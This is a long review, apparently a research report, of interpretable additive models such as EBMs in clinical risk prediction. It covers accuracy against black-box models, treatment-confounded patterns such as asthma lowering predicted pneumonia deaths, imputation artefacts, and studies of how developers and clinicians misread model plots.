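Whether a smaller model is less accurate can depend on the measure. The Münster team's main measure for readmission was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the proportion of flagged patients who really return, and recall is the proportion of returning patients whom the model flags. The highest score on this measure was 0.151, from an EBM with all 1,423 curves, which was more than anyone had time to read. Gradient boosting scored 0.123 and the final 67-curve EBM scored 0.119. On AUC, the large EBM did worse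 than the small one, with 0.652 against 0.680. The uncertainty is wide on both measures.

Yan (2026) used a black-box model to design a Cox model (a type of regression for the time until an event) that predicts falls among people over 50 in Scotland. Yan trained a large set of decision trees on the records and applied SHAP to see which variables and combinations the trees relied on. Yan used the results to recommend which variables to drop from the Cox model, which effects to model as curves, and which pairs of variables to include as interactions. Yan then tested the finished Cox model on separate patients, so errors in the SHAP values could lead to poor recommendations but could not make the final model look more accurate than it was.

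The study covered 220,341 people and scored models by the C-index, which is similar to the AUC but measures how well a model ranks people by when they fall. The redesigned model scored 0.719, very slightly better than the 0.715 of an ordinary Cox model. The method helped more when Yan started from all 409 available variables, cutting the model from 423 parameters to 129 and raising the C-index from 0.713 to 0.722. Both models in each comparison are glass boxes, so the results show the effect of better design but not whether a glass box is less accurate than a black box.

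### Rules written by a language model

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, had a large language model write a short program of clinical rules. The model drafts the rules from a statistical summary of the training data and thresholds from its own medical knowledge. It then revises them in small steps, using the cases they got wrong, and the software keeps the version that performs best on a separate group of patients. The finished program makes predictions without the language model, so a doctor can read the complete decision procedure even though a black box wrote it.

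The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a critical-care task. Half of the test patients had the outcome, so guessing would give 50%.

| Training patients | Written rules | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.1% | 58.2% | 51.9% |
| 50 | 68.0% | 70.3% | 66.6% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 74.1% | 69.7% |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 76.5% | 76.9% |
| 3,000 | 70.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

The language model's medical knowledge helped when there were almost no patients to learn from, but the EBM overtook the rules at 50 patients. On a second task, predicting depression from blood chemistry, the rules were right 56.1% of the time after 3,000 training patients, compared with 65.2% for the EBM and 68.8% for LightGBM.

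Xu and colleagues describe the rules as comparable to the best methods, relying largely on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On their test sets, a useless program that labelled every patient as ill would get an F1 of 0.667, higher than the 0.621 that the rules for depression scored after 3,000 patients. The percentage of correct answers is therefore a better guide here.

### Images, signals and notes

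Hourly measurements are the easiest of these to turn into a table. In the mortality benchmark, the additive model using summary statistics was not measurably less accurate than a neural network using the full series. This may not hold for a heart tracing with hundreds of values per second, where useful information can be in the shape of a single beat.

The concept bottleneck model is a partly readable design for images. A neural network first estimates findings that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs on a knee X-ray, and a simple model combines them into a prediction. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and reported that it graded knee X-rays about as accurately as an ordinary network. However, someone has to label the findings for training, and the simple model cannot use any finding that was not chosen in advance. Another design compares parts of a new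 image with parts of stored examples and shows the matches. Both designs still need a black box to process the image.

A regression on word counts is a readable model for doctors' notes, but it ignores word order, so it misses much of what a sentence means. The accuracy results from tabular clinical data therefore give little support for replacing a black-box image or language model with a glass-box one.

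### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC averages over every possible cut-off, but a hospital has to choose one. Suppose that 57 of every 1,000 patients leaving intensive care return or die within three days, as in the Münster data. To catch half of those 57 with the EBM, the hospital would have to flag about 257 of every 1,000 patients, and about 228 of those alarms would be false. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each leads to an extra nurse visit, but not if each means another night in intensive care. Knowing that a model's AUC is 0.01 higher would help the hospital very little with this choice.

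The predicted risks must also be accurate as probabilities, which the AUC does not measure. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 25% risk, about 25% have the outcome. *CardioMeta* (2026) points out that clinical decisions depend on probabilities as well as rankings. If a hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and its model doubles every risk, it will admit patients whose real risk is just over 10%.

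One measure of calibration is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the model's predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In Yan's study of 409 variables, the redesigned model had a slope of 0.952, compared with 0.846 for the ordinary one. This is arguably a bigger improvement than the 0.009 gain in ranking. Foundation models should be checked in the same way. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a simulation, where researchers can compare each prediction with the true risk.

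Developers can often correct poor calibration after training. Platt scaling, a common method, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. For an EBM, this rescales every contribution by the same factor and shifts the intercept, so the corrected model is still a sum of readable terms.

### Is there a trade-off?

Hegselmann and colleagues reported a trade-off between performance and interpretability in 2020. Two years later, the readmission study concluded that developers could keep a high level of human control "without sacrificing performance" on the low- to medium-dimensional data common in health care. The earlier paper compared a small additive model with a much larger one, while the later paper compared a small EBM with black boxes. Both conclusions can be true, because the earlier paper's mortality model lost performance when it was made small enough to review, and there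 was no measurable loss from the additive form itself.

Rudin's claim that interpretable models often lose negligible accuracy when the variables are meaningful fits the clinical comparisons fairly well. It fits the broader benchmark less well, because a team willing to tune many methods purely for accuracy will usually find a black box that does better. The relevant gap for a hospital is the one on its own patients, which it can measure by training both kinds of model on the same patient data.

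The choice of variables can matter more than the choice of model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with nine other methods, including two foundation models. Target leakage means that an input reveals the outcome, as when a model that screens for heart disease is given data on who already takes heart medicine. Such a leak can make any of the ten methods look accurate, but in an EBM the developer can find the suspicious variable by looking at its curve.

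## What have developers and researchers found by looking inside these models?

The best-known discovery of this kind comes from a US research project in the mid-1990s, which tested whether machine learning could predict who would die of pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described what happened and reanalysed one of the project's datasets with a forerunner of the EBM. Rich Caruana, one of InterpretML's creators, had worked on the original project.

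### Good treatment mistaken for low risk

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and the researchers considered testing them in a clinical trial. The researchers were also trying out a less accurate program that learned readable rules, and they noticed that one of its rules predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than for other patients.

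The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia described the data correctly, though doctors expect a higher risk because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

A true rule could still be dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that 11% of all patients die, 9% of those with asthma die after intensive care, and 20% of those with asthma would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on hospital records learns the 9% risk, which is correct for patients who get the usual care. But a doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know the 20% risk. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, the asthma patients lose the intensive care that made their predicted risk low.

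Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the problem. The patients with asthma in that group also went to intensive care, so the rule would make the model look more accurate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew how to fix this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried more about patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might learn that they were at low risk and recommend sending them home. The project therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but had a weight for it that the researchers could change.

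Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise interactions on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern was still there. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The team suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. They recommended investigating this and, if it proved true, removing or redrawing both terms.

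*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same data, reports that a history of chest pain lowers the predicted odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. Asthma would lower a predicted risk of 11% to about 9%. This is a small change, but the true risk without treatment could be much higher. The dataset can't be used to estimate how much higher, because everyone in it was in hospital.

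Intensive care may not fully explain the effect. An article in the North Carolina Medical Journal, based on an interview with Caruana, adds that people with asthma tend to seek help as soon as they notice symptoms. If early arrival explains most of the effect, the model would be most misleading for patients with asthma who arrive late.

Patterns caused by treatment do not always need to be corrected. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on records from almost 200,000 patients to predict who would return to a large hospital within 30 days. People with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year had a lower risk of readmission. Many of them were dialysis patients, who receive regular care at the hospital once or twice a week. That prediction remains useful as long as the visits continue, whereas sending pneumonia patients home would remove the care that keeps their risk low.

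### Jumps and reversals at treatment thresholds

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a memorable number, although most illnesses get worse gradually. Lengerich and colleagues realised that this habit should produce a recognisable pattern in a risk curve, and they used simulations to work out what it would look like.

Take creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. Suppose that without treatment the risk of death climbs steadily from 10% at a creatinine of 2.0 to 20% at 3.5, and that treatment brings any patient's risk to 12%. If doctors treat everyone above 3.5, the risk curve climbs to 20% and then suddenly drops to 12%. Patients just below 3.5 would have done better with treatment, and the best threshold would have been about 2.3, where the untreated risk passes 12%. If doctors follow the 3.5 threshold only loosely, the curve has a rounded peak instead of a sudden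 drop.

The team wrote two statistical tests to find these shapes in EBM curves. The first detects jumps by replacing each step with a straight slope and checking whether the step fits the patients' outcomes better than the slope does. The second detects places where a rising curve starts to fall. It excludes valleys because the lowest point of a curve often marks the healthy range.

They then compared three datasets from intensive care at a single Boston hospital, which together cover about three decades.

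| Measurement | Shape of the risk curve | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat | Much weaker in newer data |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Only the jump at 80 remains |
| Sodium | Risk falls above 150 mEq/L | Present in all three datasets |
| Creatinine | In the newest data, highest risk at 3–5 mg/dL, then a fall | Stronger in newer data |

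Patients with a sodium level above 155, which is dangerously high, had a lower risk than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. According to the hospital's treatment records, doctors gave more water and electrolytes once sodium passed 150, which may explain the lower risk. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply when creatinine reached 3 and again at 6. A computer system that used the creatinine curve to guide treatment might try to keep a patient's creatinine high.

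Lengerich and colleagues suggest that more patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from the treatment the sickest patients receive. This is plausible, but people on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine for years. If many of them were in intensive care for other, less serious problems, the risk curve would fall at high values even if starting dialysis earlier helped nobody. The treatment records show that care changes near the thresholds, but not that the change lowers risk.

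One of their examples from the pneumonia data fits the theory less well. Risk jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80, which they took as a sign that doctors were following a threshold. But doctors would treat patients below 80 urgently, and successful treatment should lower their risk. The jump could mean that treatment began too early and did harm, or that such low pressure is very dangerous, and the curve would look the same either way.

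### Missing and filled-in values

Some odd shapes come from how people prepared the data. Software often cannot handle empty cells, so developers fill them with estimates, most commonly the average of the recorded values. This is called imputation.

Chen and colleagues found that the risk curve for the P/F ratio, which measures how well oxygen reaches the blood, had a sharp dip at about 323 that no disease would produce. The dip appeared because the ratio was missing for 60% of patients and had been filled in with the average of the recorded values, 323.6.

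Most of the patients whose ratio wasn't measured were probably breathing well. A doctor can pinch a patient's fingertip and watch how fast the colour returns, and if it returns quickly, there is little reason to measure the ratio. The model therefore learned that a ratio of 323 means low risk. This was right for the 60% who weren't measured, so the error barely affected overall accuracy. But patients with a measured ratio of 323 had impaired lungs, and the model gave them the same low prediction.

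To fix this fault, the developer has to give missing values their own code, such as −1, and retrain the model. Redrawing the curve would not work because healthy and sick patients sit at the same point on it. Raising the curve at 323 would correct the prediction for the sick patients but worsen it for the healthy ones.

The gap in the heart-rate curve described earlier is different because it contains no patients, so Chen and colleagues could lower that whole stretch to the level of the patients with no recorded rate. The fault does no harm if future data also leave normal heart rates blank, because no patient falls in the gap. It becomes dangerous when a hospital connects the model to a monitor that records every heart rate.

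The team also wrote a program that checks for a spike at each variable's average. It flagged 4 of 13 numerical variables in the intensive-care data, including heart rate, whose spike was too small for the researchers to notice by eye.

More sophisticated imputation can distort a model more than filling in the average does. Chen and colleagues tried two popular methods that estimate a missing value from the patient's other measurements or from similar patients. The missing P/F ratios were probably near 1,000, but both methods filled in much lower numbers, presumably because they were fitted to the sicker patients whose ratios had been measured. This mixed healthy patients with sick ones at ratios from 0 to 800 and lowered the predicted risk of people with bad lungs. Filling in the average had affected only patients with ratios near 323.

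Doctors' decisions about which tests to order can also carry information about a patient's risk. The pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients without a blood urea result, and Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy. If so, the model is using a doctor's impression of the patient, which may be valuable but depends on local habits. If a hospital starts testing everyone, that information disappears. And if a result is missing because the laboratory lost the sample, the model still lowers its estimate of the patient's risk.

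Chen and colleagues trained EBMs to predict which test results were missing, to see why. Urea was more likely to be missing when the patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors see less need for a blood test when there is no fever. Sodium was rarely missing when someone had measured bilirubin, whatever the bilirubin value. This is because the larger standard blood panel includes both tests, and the basic panel includes sodium but not bilirubin.

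### Risk factors worth studying

Researchers also read EBM curves hoping to learn about disease. Bosschieter and colleagues did this with data on 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the north-western United States between 2016 and 2021. They trained one model for each of four complications and tested each on hospitals that had supplied no training data.

| Complication | Share of births studied | AUC of the EBM |
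|---|---|---|
| Severe illness of the mother | 1.5% | 0.700 |
| Shoulder dystocia (the baby's shoulder gets stuck) | 3.4% | 0.744 |
| Preterm pre-eclampsia | 1.9% | 0.767 |
| Stillbirth before labour | 0.4% | 0.710 |

The most important variable for shoulder dystocia was the baby's weight. Its contribution rose in almost a straight line between 3,250 and 4,250 grams, which surprised the researchers. The second most important was the mother's height, with shorter women at higher risk. Doctors don't usually treat height as a major risk factor for this complication. The team speculates that taller women have wider pelvic openings, but also points out that height is related to social background.

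A follow-up study could test the pelvis explanation by adding pelvic measurements to the model. If height matters because of the pelvis, it should then lose most of its importance. The birthweight curve is based on the baby's actual weight, which doctors can only estimate before the birth, so the model's predictions would be less accurate in the delivery room.

Some variables mattered less than expected. In a model of severe maternal illness, the mother's age had little importance, although doctors traditionally consider it a major factor. An additive model attributes to age only what the other variables leave unexplained. This model also included pre-eclampsia and diabetes, so their terms may capture part of the effect of age.

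Long-standing high blood pressure was also less important for predicting stillbirth than the researchers expected. They suggest this is because doctors watch these women closely and deliver their babies earlier. If so, the extra care lowered the observed risk, as it did with asthma, and concluding that high blood pressure is harmless in pregnancy would repeat the mistake in the 1990s models.

The researchers filled in missing numerical values with the average, as in the P/F example, so a narrow jump at the average body-mass index could come from imputation rather than treatment.

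Van Ness and colleagues started their heart-failure study with a much larger set of 1,590 variables. In a set this large, some variables nearly duplicate each other, such as the average and the latest result of the same laboratory test, and the model divides their importance between them. The team therefore used a program called ControlBurn to select a smaller set before training the EBM. They report that their models confirmed known risk factors and identified new ones.

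Selecting variables makes the ranking clearer, but it also affects which risk factors researchers find. If the program keeps only one of two related variables, it may keep the better predictor and drop the one closer to the cause. A new risk factor found this way is a good reason to start a study, but it isn't enough for a doctor to decide what to treat.

### Working out what caused a shape

The age curve in the pneumonia model has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement as one possible explanation for the first, since it can change a person's activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor. For the second, they suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They add that the model may have fitted noise, or that age may be a proxy for another variable, perhaps one that nobody recorded.

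They suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists. The Boston data offer a rough check, with jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80. Those patients had many different illnesses and were all in intensive care, so the comparison does not rule out a retirement effect in pneumonia. Still, it would be unwise to treat either the retirement jump or the jump at 86 as a general fact about ageing.

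Some oddities are much harder to explain than others. A recording fault is often quick to confirm, because a developer can see in the table that thousands of patients have the same value. Other oddities need someone who knows the hospital, as in Münster, where reviewers linked a strange curve to a change in a clotting test. Treatment effects are the hardest, because records show who received a treatment but not what would have happened without it. Lengerich and colleagues accept that proving a causal link between thresholds and deaths will take prospective studies, which follow patients forward from a planned starting point.

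A larger dataset helps with only some of these questions. Bosschieter and colleagues retrained their pre-eclampsia model on increasingly large samples, and the curve for body-mass index began to settle quickly after 2,000 births, only 39 of which involved pre-eclampsia. A stable curve is less likely to be noise. But if every hospital treats patients at the same threshold, more records from those hospitals will reproduce the same jump.

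The published examples probably also make the method look more successful than it is. Caruana is an author of the pneumonia, threshold, missing-value and pregnancy papers, so most of this evidence comes from people close to the software. They naturally describe the curves they could explain well. None of the four papers reports how many odd shapes the researchers investigated without finding a cause.

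### Would plots of a black-box model have shown the same things?

Other types of model would often learn the same misleading patterns. The asthma pattern was in the data, and Lengerich and colleagues report that such effects do not depend on the type of model. Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees and neural networks to make the same mistake about normal heart rates.

Researchers could also have found the asthma pattern in a neural network without much difficulty, by running every patient through it twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the average predictions. This is how partial dependence works for a yes-or-no variable. The researchers of the 1990s feared the patterns they had not thought of, but software can now draw a partial dependence plot for each of the 46 variables in the pneumonia dataset.

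Post-hoc plots have revealed similar oddities. *Acinetobacter baumannii complex-caused bloodstream infection in ICU during a 12-year period* used SHAP to examine a black-box model of severe sepsis. Most of the twelve leading variables had a threshold where the predicted risk changed abruptly, such as a lactate level of 2.5. High blood urea nitrogen appeared to protect patients, although high creatinine, another sign of poor kidney function, raised their predicted risk. The researchers noticed the contradiction and discussed how nutrition and bleeding also affect urea.

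Explanations of black-box models and the scores from a glass-box model can both reveal a pattern that is strong and already familiar. Hernandez, Ramon-Julvez and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided diagnosis of multiple sclerosis*, examined retinal scans from 59 patients and 111 healthy people. They used SHAP to explain two black-box models and used an EBM's own scores to explain it. The explanations pointed to thinning in a part of the retina that doctors already knew the disease usually damages.

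The main advantage of a glass-box model is that its plots together show everything the model can do. For example, a black-box model might lower the predicted risk by four percentage points for old patients with asthma and raise it by four for young ones. If the two groups are equally large, the partial dependence plot would show no effect of asthma. SHAP values for individual patients would probably reveal two clusters, but someone would still have to work out that age separates them. An EBM can treat the two groups differently only if it has a term for asthma and age together, and that term has its own plot. A reviewer would have to read every plot to see the whole model, however, and an EBM may have more than a hundred.

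Partial dependence can also mislead by including unrealistic patients. To calculate the risk at a creatinine of 8, the software gives that value to every patient, including those whose other results show healthy kidneys. Such patients hardly exist, so the black-box model's output for them may be meaningless. An EBM's curve avoids this problem because it comes directly from the model's table.

Neither approach can show a variable that nobody recorded. Pregnancy, the researchers' example of a hidden danger, is not among the 46 variables in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues reanalysed, so even their readable model had no pregnancy curve to inspect. At best, a reviewer might have noticed something odd among young women.

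None of these studies compared the number of faults found by reviewers using an EBM with the number found by reviewers using SHAP plots, so how much the advantage matters in practice is uncertain. The difference is clearer when a developer has to fix a known fault. To remove asthma from a black-box model, a developer normally has to retrain it, and the new model may relearn part of the pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease, which are also in the pneumonia data. In an EBM, the developer can delete or redraw just the asthma term. The term for chronic lung disease would still lower the predicted risk, so the developer would have to check that one too.

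## Do developers read the plots correctly?

The researchers who found the faults in the pneumonia and intensive-care models were experts, and some had helped write the software. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues found that other developers often miss similar faults, even when a plot shows them clearly. Three of InterpretML's four creators co-wrote the paper, so they had no obvious reason to make the tool look bad.

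### Planted faults

The team first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company and listed six common problems in their work. It then built all six problems into a test, using 1994 US census data on who earned more than $50,000 a year. The team altered some columns and trained two models of almost equal accuracy, InterpretML's additive model and a black-box model that it explained with SHAP.

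Eleven data scientists then each explored one of the models. Six worked with the additive model and five with SHAP, and all had a printed tutorial. The table shows how many noticed each problem.

| Problem | How the team built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
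| Redundant variables | Education included in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into four wide groups | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A question about how to improve the model from 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

The participants did well on the last two problems, which depend more on general judgement than on reading a curve. But they noticed the four faults in the data only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the marking was generous and counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. The questions also named the variable concerned, which is help that a developer reviewing a hundred plots alone would not have.

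The age column had the same kind of fault as the P/F ratio, and it produced a spike in the curve at 38. One participant using the additive model commented on the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another, using SHAP, ran a statistical test on the same faulty data, found that the result agreed with the plot, and reported the highest possible confidence. On average, participants rated their understanding of the plots 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and widely used.

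### The survey

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Each saw plots from one of the two tools. For 97 participants, the team rearranged the variable names so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important.

People who saw the additive model's plots answered more factual questions correctly and found the task less tiring than those who saw SHAP plots. This is evidence for glass-box models, but the two packages also draw their charts differently, which may explain part of the gap.

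The rearranged names made participants less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they were using the additive model. But they rated it just as ready for use as those who saw the correct plots did, and few in either group wrote down any suspicion about the data or the model. About two-thirds of all survey participants rated the model as more ready than not.

Many participants could find a value on a plot without knowing what it meant. The researchers asked them to describe the score axis, which for an EBM shows a variable's contribution in log-odds. For the curves of single variables, only 1.9% described it accurately and another 7.5% gave a partly correct answer. About 43% repeated the axis title, and the rest did not understand it. A common mistake was to read the score as the model's prediction. A developer who made this mistake with a mortality model might think a score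 of zero means no risk of death, when it means an average contribution.

People with more experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use. But experience was not a reliable safeguard, as its correlation with confidence in the model was only −0.27. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in the rearranged plots.

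### Later experiments

*Gamut*, a 2019 study of an interactive display for additive models, found that professional data scientists wanted to use the display in their own work. But people can like a tool and still misread it, and *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) found that ready-made plots could even do harm. In this experiment, 119 practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about a version of the same census data. One group had a black-box model without ready-made explanations, and four groups had interpretability tools.

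| Group | People | Correct answers | Minutes spent | Effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| EBM plots | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Interactive dashboard, EBM | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Interactive dashboard, SHAP | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would give 40%, and the groups with tools did little better. They probably weren't guessing, because the researchers had written wrong answers that would appeal to someone who only glanced at the plot. For example, one question showed the bars for one person and asked what the model had predicted. The bars added up to a high income, but one wrong answer cited the large negative intercept.

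The first group could also get explanations, by writing their own code or opening hints that led to similar outputs. They used about three of the five hints, compared with 1.4 in the EBM group. The experiment therefore compared people who were given plots with people who had to work to get them. The extra work may have made the first group think harder about the data. If so, a hospital could ask reviewers to write down the shape they expect before they see each curve, though this experiment did not test that.

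Expertise may not solve the problem either. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP plots of a black-box model. Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%, with similar confidence. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance. The study is more useful for its observation that novices went through the plots thoroughly, while experts had their own hypotheses and skimmed.

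Naqvi and colleagues also had to abandon their first round of recruitment. It had brought in 400 people with high scores on a test of AI knowledge, but interviews showed that most lacked that knowledge and were using generative AI during the study. Anonymous online surveys of developers are harder to trust if this is common.

Complicated plots take more effort to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and Rosenberger (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people how much mental effort additive-model curves required, using 144 plots. The number of peaks and valleys in a curve could predict their answers. The study measured perceived effort, not mistakes. A smoother curve is also not always better, since smoothing away the dip at the average P/F ratio would have hidden the fault.

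Plots of interactions are even harder to read. *FINCH* (2025) studied a tool for black-box models. All the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning, but they all struggled with the display of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

Training could help. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) tested a different explanation tool with ten practitioners. Most used it successfully but had trouble with the starting probability of each outcome, which plays a similar role to an EBM's intercept. The study recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced users. A printed tutorial alone is probably not enough, since the participants who missed the planted faults in the 2020 study also had one.

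### Correlated variables

A developer who understands the axes can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct plot. One reason is that the model splits an effect between correlated variables, so education may look unimportant when it appears in two columns of the data.

The coma scores in the Münster mortality model are a more complicated case. The model had one curve for the total score and one for each of its components (eye opening, speech and movement). Lower scores mean deeper unconsciousness. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that having to read such related curves together undermines a main attraction of additive models, which is that people can examine one curve at a time.

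The total score is the sum of the component scores, so the same risk can be divided between the total's curve and the components' curves in infinitely many ways. The invented models below all add 0.30 to the log-odds of death for each point a patient loses on any component.

| Model | Contribution per point lost on the total | Contribution per point lost on a component | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
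| A | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| B | 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| C | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.30 |

All three models give every patient the same risk. But in model C, the curve for the total coma score makes a deeper coma look protective. A reviewer who noticed this and deleted the curve would make the model worse, because each lost point would then add 0.40. Purification cannot determine which version is right, because it only moves effects between pairs of variables and single-variable curves.

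Developers can check for this by finding related variables before training and adding up their contributions for each patient. Testing how well all the other variables together predict each one is better than comparing variables two at a time, because a total may be only moderately correlated with each of its parts. Developers can also drop either the total or its components and retrain. If the accuracy hardly changes, the model did not need both. If speech and movement nearly always decline together, neither check can establish how much of the risk belongs to each.

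### Equally accurate models with different curves

Models' curves can also differ because their training methods favour different shapes. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several kinds of additive model on ten datasets. The four best kinds had average AUCs within 0.002 of each other, but their curves often differed. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect: many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

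The most troubling example came from the COMPAS data on reoffending. A model built from splines (smooth curves) showed a strong effect of race, and the ordinary EBM of the time, which updated the variables in rotation, also showed a clear effect. A "greedy" version of the EBM, which always updates the most useful variable next, showed almost none. The AUCs of the greedy and spline models, 0.745 and 0.743, were too close to be a good reason to prefer either model's result.

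A model can treat racial groups differently even when its curve for race is flat. A greedy method can give most of the weight to stronger variables that are correlated with race, which leaves the race curve flat. It can also neglect variables that matter mainly for small groups. On the census data, the greedy model's error was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category. InterpretML currently mixes greedy steps with rotation. Chang and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so their results do not show how much this mixture hides.

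Jumps in a curve can also come from the training method. In intensive care data, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure showed risk dipping suddenly near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attributed the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. The spline model was too smooth to show the dips.

The same paper contains a reason to doubt this explanation. The researchers kept the real patients' measurements but replaced their outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth blood-pressure curve. EBMs trained on these data still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, although the true curve had neither. Treatment thresholds may still explain part of the pattern in the real data, but the shape alone is weak evidence for them.

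Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based additive models such as the EBM overall, partly because they are good at exposing local faults like the P/F dip. But the EBM was not the best at recovering known curves. Across six datasets, its worst-case score averaged 38 on a scale where 100 marks the best method, while a method that favours flat curves averaged 54.

Developers have several ways to check a suspicious shape:

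- **Refit on resampled data.** Train the model again on many random selections of patients and see whether the shape persists. All the records from one patient should stay together, since the Boston database has 53,423 intensive-care stays from only 38,597 people. If the shape comes and goes, it is probably noise. If it persists, it could still come from a recording error or from the training method.
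- **Compare algorithms.** Train a spline model or a logistic regression on the same data. When the curves disagree, the reviewer knows where to look, but the comparison does not establish which is right. Agreement isn't proof either, since different methods can all learn that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia.
- **Simulate a smooth truth.** Repeat the experiment with artificial outcomes. If the EBM draws the jump again, the jump is poor evidence of anything in the real outcomes. If it doesn't, the jump more likely comes from the data, but the developer still does not know its cause.

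For a sensitive variable such as race, the developer should also compare the model's errors between groups, even when the curve is flat. This can expose unequal performance, but the estimates are unreliable for very small groups, such as the 11 Native Americans in the COMPAS data.

### Association and effect

Even a curve that passes all these checks shows only an association. It describes how predicted risk differs between patients with different values of one variable but the same values of the model's other variables, not what would happen if a doctor changed that value.

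Suppose a patient with pneumonia is breathing 35 times a minute, which raises the model's predicted risk of death. A sedative could slow the breathing to 18 and lower the predicted risk, but the infection would remain and the sedative might make the patient worse. The new prediction is based on patients in the training data who breathed 18 times a minute, most of them for reasons other than a sedative.

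Interactive tools make this mistake easy, because users can change a value and watch the prediction change. People also readily invent a cause to fit a plot. In the 2020 survey, one participant approved of the model predicting higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they were more likely to inherit assets, although the plot contained no evidence for that explanation.

The other variables in a model can also hide a real effect. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, and a model includes both the drug and the patient's blood pressure during treatment. The blood-pressure curve may account for the whole benefit, leaving the drug with a contribution near zero. A developer could wrongly conclude that the drug doesn't work.

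Developers can check a causal reading by asking clinicians what determines each variable's value, looking for treatments in the records, and retraining the model with and without the variables that might explain the association. If an apparent effect disappears when severity of illness is added, severity may explain it. But adding a variable through which a treatment affects the outcome can also make a real effect disappear, so developers need medical knowledge to interpret the result. Retraining also cannot account for unrecorded causes. To find out whether changing a value helps patients, researchers need a randomised trial, or an observational study designed for that question with assumptions that clinicians can defend.

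## What happens when clinicians review and edit a model before use?

In two studies at the University Hospital in Münster, Germany, clinicians reviewed a model's curves before anyone used it. In the first, twelve doctors read the curves fairly well but disagreed about which ones to keep. In the second, a team of three reviewed a whole model and removed about a fifth of its functions.

### Twelve doctors, eight shape functions

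Hegselmann and colleagues recruited the twelve doctors from the hospital's anaesthesia and intensive care department to review part of their mortality model. The doctors watched a ten-minute video about the model and its plots. They then filled in a paper questionnaire, with an interactive version of the plots on a computer beside them.

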